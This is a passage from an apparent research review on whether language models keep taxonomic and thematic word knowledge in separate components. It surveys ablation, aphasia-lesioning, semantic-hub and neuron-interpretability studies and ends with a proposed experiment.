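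On average, removing the phrase-based set harmed judgements about phrase-based grammars more than removing the positional set did, and the reverse was true for positional grammars. Random removals did less damage than either. The selective pattern appeared in two versions of Llama 3.1, a Mistral model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model. In Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen 2 model, the two ablations had similar effects, and the results for Japanese were inconsistent.

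Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that specialisation may increase with the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, since the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters showed selective effects and Llama 2, with 7 billion, did not.

Models have seen countless sentences that follow phrase-based rules and very few that follow the positional ones, so the two sets of components might simply reflect familiar and unfamiliar text. The researchers tested this by replacing every English word with an invented one. Removing the phrase-based components found with real English still harmed judgements about phrase-based nonsense sentences more than positional ones, so familiarity with the words is not the main explanation. But all the evidence comes from one task, and the researchers acknowledge that judging grammar may itself make a model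 more sensitive to valid structures.

### Syntax and meaning as directions

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, removed directions instead of individual units. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. To isolate the syntax of a sentence such as "We must carefully observe the rules", they averaged the model's vectors for other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "You could neatly arrange the items". To isolate its meaning, they averaged the vectors for its translations into six languages. If $x$ is the sentence's vector and $c$ is one of these averages, they removed the shared part with

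$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot c}{|c|^2}\,c$$

For example, if $x = (3, 1)$ and $c = (2, 0)$, the result is $(0, 1)$. The component of $x$ along $c$ is now zero, and the rest is unchanged.

The researchers then measured how close each sentence's vector remained to that of a sentence with the same syntax and to that of a paraphrase. Removing the syntax average reduced similarity to the sentence with the same syntax, and removing the meaning average reduced similarity to the paraphrase. Removing meaning had no significant effect on syntactic similarity, but removing syntax had a stronger effect on similarity in meaning. Acevedo and colleagues therefore describe the separation as partial.

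One possible reason for the imbalance is that sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech also tend to share some meaning. Both example sentences describe people doing something to several things in a certain manner. The syntax average may therefore contain some meaning, while averaging over six languages removes much of the syntax. The study also measured distances between vectors, not what the model could still do, so it doesn't show that the model uses these directions.

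The method would suit word relations. A researcher could average the vectors for things of the same kind as a dog, such as *bear*, *wolf* and *horse*, and separately average the vectors for things that go with a dog, such as *leash*, *bone* and *kennel*. She could then remove each average from the vector for *dog* while the model answers taxonomic and thematic questions.

### Damage that imitates aphasia

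Several teams have damaged language models and compared the results with the speech of people with aphasia. This work is closer to the dispute about the brain, but most of it concerns types of aphasia rather than types of knowledge.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They switched off each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much the model's answer then resembled a chosen type of aphasia. They removed heads in that order until the classifier labelled the model's answer as that type, then restored every head whose removal was unnecessary for the effect.

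The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. It found sets of heads whose removal produced the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia or the fluent but irrelevant speech of Wernicke's aphasia. This is weak evidence for separate components because the two sets overlapped. For the same model and task, they typically shared 54 per cent of the smaller set, and overall they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. A head whose removal made an answer more like Broca's aphasia usually made it more like Wernicke's too.

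The damage was also specific to the prompt. On new prompts, the damaged models still did badly, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The search had found heads that produced a particular kind of answer to a particular question. A search for taxonomic components could go wrong in the same way if it kept removing heads until the model failed a fixed set of questions.

Adding a direction to the activations of an undamaged model worked better on new prompts. At least one of two experts recognised the intended type in about 64 per cent of the coherent answers. The directions for the two types were very similar, with typical cosines between 0.79 and 0.90. When the researchers subtracted the direction common to all aphasia, the remainders pointed away from each other. Subtracting an average that includes both types produces some of that opposition by itself. Still, adding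 only the Wernicke remainder made the classifier favour Wernicke's aphasia in every model and task. Two deficits can therefore share most of their direction and still differ in a small part that researchers can isolate.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports a broader survey of 112,426 outputs from five damaged models, each with about 1 billion parameters. Another language model checked each output for 21 symptoms. Damage to MLPs made unclear or off-topic answers somewhat more common, while damage to attention led to relatively more problems with fluency and sound. The difference was reliable but small. Across all symptoms, the two profiles were 3.7 percentage points apart, or 8.1 when the researchers removed a component completely.

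The damaged models did not closely resemble patients. Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2 per cent of the texts from patients and control speakers but in only 0.3 per cent of the models' outputs. Repetitive loops appeared in 10.9 per cent of the human texts and 43.4 per cent of the models' outputs. The researchers conclude that reports of similarities to particular types of aphasia, such as *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, leave out much larger differences.

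Picture naming could provide more direct evidence, because a damaged model might call a dog "bear", a taxonomic error, or "leash", a thematic one. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to single layers of LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images. They used data from 214 stroke patients to create a formula that predicts the location of a person's brain damage from the kinds of naming error the person makes. They then entered the damaged model's errors into this formula. In 67 per cent of the tests, the predicted damage was more similar to the real damage of patients with similar errors than to that of random patients.

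This result reveals little about how the model is organised. The formula uses only the proportions of each kind of error, and the researchers chose the matching patients by the same proportions, so an invented list of errors could also pass the test, provided the formula works for people. The correlation was also only 0.013 higher on average than with random patients. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves say a match does not imply that brains and models work in the same way.

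*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* describes similar damage to the same model. The researchers found a setting that matched at least six of seven response categories for 97.8 per cent of 278 patients, but they searched 4,000 settings with 50 random variations of each. When they drew only five settings at a time, they matched 35 per cent of patients and 26 per cent of artificial profiles that kept the frequency of each error but not the links between errors.

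The two naming studies also differ on which layers cause semantic errors when damaged. Fridriksson and colleagues found that these errors were most common after damage to roughly layers 8 to 20, and that the earliest layers were relatively robust. The other study found them mainly after damage to layers 17 to 29, and found that the earliest layers were the most fragile. The studies used different ranges of noise, which may explain the difference, but results that vary this much make it hard to tell which layers serve which functions.

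None of these studies scores taxonomic and thematic naming errors separately. Both naming studies use a single semantic category, which for a picture of a dog would include both "bear" (taxonomic) and "leash" (thematic). The survey of symptoms also has one label for semantically wrong words. One of the published examples, "corn" for a picture of peas, is clearly taxonomic. Researchers could rescore the existing answers with little work to see whether damage to different layers changes the balance between the two kinds of error.

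### Finer distinctions and shared steps

Some of this evidence suggests that abilities are less separate when the distinctions between them are finer. In Han and colleagues' models, removing language neurons harmed other language tasks about 44 times as much as it harmed reasoning. The ratios for the three kinds of reasoning were lower, between 4 and 11. Tasks within one domain were much harder to separate, since removing the neurons for one usually harmed the others. The heads for the two types of aphasia also overlapped heavily.

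The findings on grammar do not fit this trend. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured overlap as a share of one set and found that grammatical phenomena from different categories shared between 2 and 10 per cent of their components. Han and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap $J$. For sets of equal size, the share is $2J/(1+J)$, so their Jaccard overlap of 3.0 per cent between domains means that two tasks shared about 6 per cent of their neurons. By this rough measure, quantifiers and agreement, which both belong to grammar, are about as separate as language and arithmetic. The comparison is only approximate because the studies used different models and selected different kinds and amounts of components.

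A better explanation may be that abilities overlap when they require the same steps. All three kinds of agreement require a model to check whether two words match, and all three share many units. Two rules about quantifiers may have little in common except the words involved. This explanation also fits the factual relations in Llama 2, where the neurons for mothers and fathers overlapped far more than those for occupation and playing position.

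Taxonomic and thematic questions share some steps and probably differ in others. To answer either kind of question about dogs, a model has to work out what a dog is, then find what resembles a dog (taxonomic) or what accompanies one (thematic). Ablation would therefore most likely show partial separation, with many components that matter for both relations and fewer that matter mainly for one. This is a guess based on results for other abilities, and no experiment has tested it.

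A test with too few questions could easily miss a partial separation between taxonomic and thematic knowledge. Removing the neurons for social reasoning reduced performance by 7.9 per cent within that domain and 2.0 per cent outside it, a difference of about 6 points. With 500 questions of each kind, a difference of that size would be only about twice the standard error, so it would be barely distinguishable from chance. Using 2,000 questions of each kind would halve the standard error.

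## Evidence for a shared hub and for distributed storage

Components that matter for both taxonomic and thematic relations could form a hub, a compact part of the model that every kind of question depends on, or they could be scattered through the model. Researchers have found something they call a hub in language models, but they were studying how models combine different languages and kinds of input, not how models relate a dog to a bear (taxonomic) or to a leash (thematic).

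### One space for many kinds of input

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) based *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* on the hub-and-spoke account of the brain. They proposed that a model's early layers turn every input, whether English, Chinese, computer code or an image, into a shared representation of its meaning. The middle layers would work with this representation, and the last layers would turn the result back into the right language or format. Alternatively, a model might reserve a different part of its activation space for each kind of input.

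To find out, they ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they recorded the vector at the end of the English sentence ($h_e$), the vector at the end of its translation ($h_c$) and the vectors for unrelated Chinese sentences ($h_u$). If the model uses a shared code, then

$$\cos(h_e, h_c) > \cos(h_e, h_u)$$

Translations had a higher cosine similarity than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The comparison is necessary because even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity when a layer's vectors all point in roughly the same direction.

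The same held for other kinds of input. The vector for "5+3" was closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value, although the two expressions share no numbers. Images were closer to their own captions than to other captions in two models that accept images, and sounds were closer to their own labels in a model that accepts audio.

Wu and colleagues also used a method called the logit lens to find the word nearest to each layer's vector. The method takes the model's final step, which turns a vector into predictions of the next token, and applies it to the vectors of earlier layers. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, its vectors from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself, and the model produced Chinese only at the end.

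The models differed on this test. Llama 2 and Llama 3, which learned mostly from English, passed through English words on the way to Chinese ones. Baichuan 2, which learned mostly from Chinese, passed through Chinese words when the text was English. BLOOM learned from a more even mixture of languages, and its middle layers were not close to any one language; the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. BLOOM still represented translations similarly, so a shared code does not have to resemble a particular language. But it did little better than chance when the researchers compared sentences with formal descriptions of who did what to whom. The researchers suggest that weaker models may share less.

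### Steering through the shared space

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model uses the similarity between vectors by changing them, since similarity alone does not prove that it does. They subtracted a middle-layer vector for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference to Llama 3's vectors while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. The continuations became more positive, and reversing the subtraction made them more negative. The English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

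In another experiment, a model was about to complete "4=1+" with "3". The researchers added the difference between the vectors for the English words "two" and "three". At the most effective strength, the model wrote "2" and then "+1" in more than 90 per cent of cases, which kept the sum correct. Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the change affected the model's reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the model read the "2" it had just written and finished the sum from there. In a third experiment, they used the English words "start" and "end" to make Llama 2 write a Python command with two arguments instead of one, which worked up to 67 per cent of the time.

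These results are good evidence that the middle layers use a code shared across languages and formats. They do not show that the code depends on a small set of components, because the researchers added vectors and never removed anything. The proposed hub in the brain is a piece of tissue, and damage to it destroys concepts, whereas the hub in these models is a way of arranging vectors in layers that every token passes through.

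Wu and colleagues also did not test taxonomic against thematic relations. Suppose a middle layer had one unit for the kind of thing a word names and another for the scene it belongs to. If the English word *dog* and its Chinese translation both had the value 1 on each unit, their vectors would be identical and the layer would pass the translation test. Yet removing either unit would destroy only one kind of knowledge, taxonomic for the first and thematic for the second. Translation preserves both relations, so a language model could have a semantic hub of this sort with two specialised components inside it.

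### Spokes in a model trained on text

If the middle layers are the hub, the spokes of a text-only model would be its languages and notations, together with the early and late layers that handle them. The analogy with the brain is weak here because English and Chinese texts supply mostly the same facts about a dog, whereas sight and hearing supply different ones. Unlike the networks of Jackson and colleagues, which had to combine their sources, a language model can learn from English alone that dogs resemble bears. The benefit of a hub is instead that the model's languages share a code, so it doesn't have to learn the resemblance separately in each one.

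Training a language model on images as well as text gives it something closer to a real spoke. In the hub-and-spoke account, visual features help to form concepts, so this training might be expected to reorganise the model's taxonomic knowledge. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven text-only models with versions that had further training that included images.

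Their test, TaxonomiGQA, used no images; each item described a scene in words and asked a yes-or-no question about an object in it, such as a dog. Further versions replaced *dog* with a broader term such as *canine*, *mammal* or *animal*, so the model had to know that a dog belongs to that category. Four more versions substituted a wrong category. The model got credit only if it answered the original question and all four wrong-category versions correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3 per cent of the time.

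The model with visual training did better than its text-only counterpart in six of the seven pairs, even though the test was entirely in words. Memory of the original image questions does not seem to explain this, because most of these models did little better than chance when the researchers left out the description of the scene. The models with visual training also did substantially better on Rodriguez and colleagues' "daxable" questions in five of the seven pairs.

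Qin, Varghese and colleagues then tested whether visual training changes taxonomic knowledge itself. They asked the models directly whether, for example, a cat is a feline, and the two models in most pairs did about equally well. They also used a method designed to reveal hierarchies to measure how close together each model places different concepts. For every pair, the distances before and after visual training had a correlation of at least 0.95. They conclude that visual training leaves taxonomic knowledge largely unchanged and makes models better at using it in a task.

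This counts against the idea that a model needs a visual spoke to organise concepts by kind. These models had learned their categories before they saw an image, though, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a model learned from images and text together from the start. It also had no thematic questions. If colour and shape feed a taxonomic hub, as Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira suggest for the brain, visual training should help more with pairs like dog and bear than with pairs like dog and leash. The same seven pairs of models could test that prediction.

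Two models with nearly the same taxonomic knowledge can have clearly different scores on questions that require it, so an ablation that lowers a taxonomic score might have damaged the model's ability to use the knowledge without removing the knowledge itself. Researchers who study stroke patients are divided over the same ambiguity.

### Features that share neurons

Superposition is the main reason to expect distributed storage with no hub. For example, a layer with two neurons could hold three features, one for animals, one for walks and one for music.

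| Active feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Walk | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Music | −1 | 0 |

To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row of the table and adds the results. If only the animal feature is active, the reading for animal is $0.5\times0.5 + 0.87\times0.87$, or about 1, and those for walk and music are both about −0.5. If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, it recovers the animal feature exactly.

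The scheme fails when too many features are active together. With animal and walk both active, the two neurons have activations of 1 and 0, and the reading for each feature falls to 0.5. With all three features active, the activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Since the word *dog* may well activate both an animal feature and a walk feature, a model would probably do better to overlap each with an unrelated feature, such as one for music or tax law. This is some reason to doubt that superposition would make a word's taxonomic and thematic features overlap with each other in particular.

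If a model did overlap taxonomic and thematic knowledge, removing single neurons would mislead a researcher, as it does when features are rotated across units. In the example, animal and walk look the same when the second neuron is removed, while removing the first neuron only reduces each reading to 0.75.

Removing a feature's direction works better but can still weaken other features. If a researcher removes the animal direction completely, the walk reading also drops, from 1 to 0.75, because the two directions are not at right angles. The side effect is much smaller in a real layer, which has thousands of dimensions and so can hold many directions that are nearly at right angles. If the cosine between two directions is 0.1, removing one weakens the other by only 1 per cent.

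### The new case for single neurons

Superposition became a popular explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped make that example famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread it. He thinks the neuron detects a V-shaped outline that cats' faces and the fronts of cars share.

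Cammarata's essay also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single thing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely.

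Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to steam engines and to stories of other voyages. He treats these weaker responses as offshoots of the neuron's main job. But a person and his hat are related thematically, while two voyages are related taxonomically. His audit would therefore count a neuron that responded strongly to dogs and weakly to both bears and leashes as having one job, although it would link *dog* to both kinds of partner. Classifying the offshoots as taxonomic or thematic would make the audit much more useful for this question.

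Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they kept the most active 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

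They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. An AI agent then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would be active. The second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

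The 95 per cent figure comes from an easy comparison. A description such as "text about dogs" would separate passages about dogs from random text, but it could not show whether the neuron helps with the taxonomic relation dog–bear or the thematic relation dog–leash. The descriptions are also most accurate for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Average loss could rise only slightly even if a few kinds of knowledge were severely damaged, such as weak thematic associations that rarely matter in ordinary text.

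The paper tested sparsity in only one model, and later work suggests that other models need a larger share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high in the largest.

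### Facts spread over many readable neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, which can be negative. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

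One example is a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has the single function of promoting the name *John*. An automatic description of the neuron, written from the texts that activate it, did not mention the name.

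Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to study how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the facts were distributed across neurons. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret much of what each one contributes.

Like the Goodfire audit, this finding is of little help in distinguishing taxonomic from thematic relations, because a bear (taxonomic) and a leash (thematic) are both related to a dog. A neuron that promoted both words would probably not count as adding two unrelated concepts. The finding also concerns the neurons, not the residual stream they write to. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, and each adds its vector to a list of only 4,096 numbers, so the vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has one clear meaning. Ablating neurons could therefore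 separate taxonomic from thematic knowledge in a model where ablating units in a layer's output would harm both.

Neurons may also be a practical choice for such a study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described with as few active MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Using neurons avoids training an extra network, which might itself merge or split the features of interest.

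### Scattered but selective

A set of components can be both distributed and specialised, because "distributed" describes how widely the components are spread and "specialised" describes what they do. For example, a model with 32 layers of 10,000 neurons each could have 100 neurons in every layer that serve taxonomic relations and a different 100 that serve thematic ones.

Removing one whole layer would take away about 3 per cent of each group, and removing a random 1 per cent of all neurons would take away about 1 per cent of each. Either way, the model would lose a little of both kinds of knowledge, and the researcher might conclude that every part of the model stores both. Removing the 3,200 taxonomic neurons, also 1 per cent of the total, could destroy taxonomic knowledge and leave thematic knowledge almost intact, so the two kinds are separable in this model even though each is distributed.

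A brain could have such an arrangement too, but neither a stroke nor a scan would easily reveal it, because strokes destroy neighbouring tissue and each point in a scan averages over many cells. In a language model, a neuron's position within its layer doesn't matter, since swapping two neurons along with their connections would leave the layer's output unchanged. A model's two specialised components can therefore be scattered sets of neurons, whereas the dual-hub account of the brain requires two distinct regions.

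The neurons for factual relations in Llama 2 were partly specialized by relation, since removing a few thousand of them harmed some relations much more than others. However, the sets for different relations overlapped, and some neurons could compensate for the loss of others.

### Telling a hub from scattered specialisation

To test whether taxonomic and thematic knowledge share components, a researcher could locate the neurons for each relation by comparison with unrelated pairs, divide them into those that rank highly for both relations and those that rank highly for only one, and remove equal numbers from each group. Counting the layers that contain relevant neurons, or finding that few neurons are active for each token, cannot answer this question. The scores below are invented and assume the intact model scores 90 on both kinds of question and guessing gives 50.

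| Neurons removed | Hub: taxonomic | Hub: thematic | Scattered specialisation: taxonomic | Scattered specialisation: thematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High for both relations | 58 | 60 | 84 | 83 |
| High for taxonomic only | 86 | 87 | 61 | 86 |
| High for thematic only | 87 | 85 | 87 | 63 |
| Random, same layers | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |

A model could also show large drops in all of the first three rows, which would mean that it has both a hub and specialised neurons. If it showed no large drop in any row, the researcher should remove more neurons before concluding that it has neither, because Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons to disrupt one fact.

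She should also check whether the knowledge is gone or the model just fails to use it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied methods meant to remove hazardous information from models, and found that most of them appeared to hide it instead. Rewording the questions, or giving hints as clinicians do with patients, might bring back an answer that an ablation had only made harder to reach.

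Finally, running this experiment in two languages would test whether the taxonomic neurons belong to the semantic hub. A researcher could locate them with English pairs such as dog–bear, remove them, and ask about both relations in Chinese. If they do belong to the hub, taxonomic scores should fall in Chinese too, and the wording of the English questions could not explain the result. If thematic scores did not fall in either language, and removing the thematic neurons lowered only thematic scores, the model would have a single hub for its languages, with separate components for the two relations within it.
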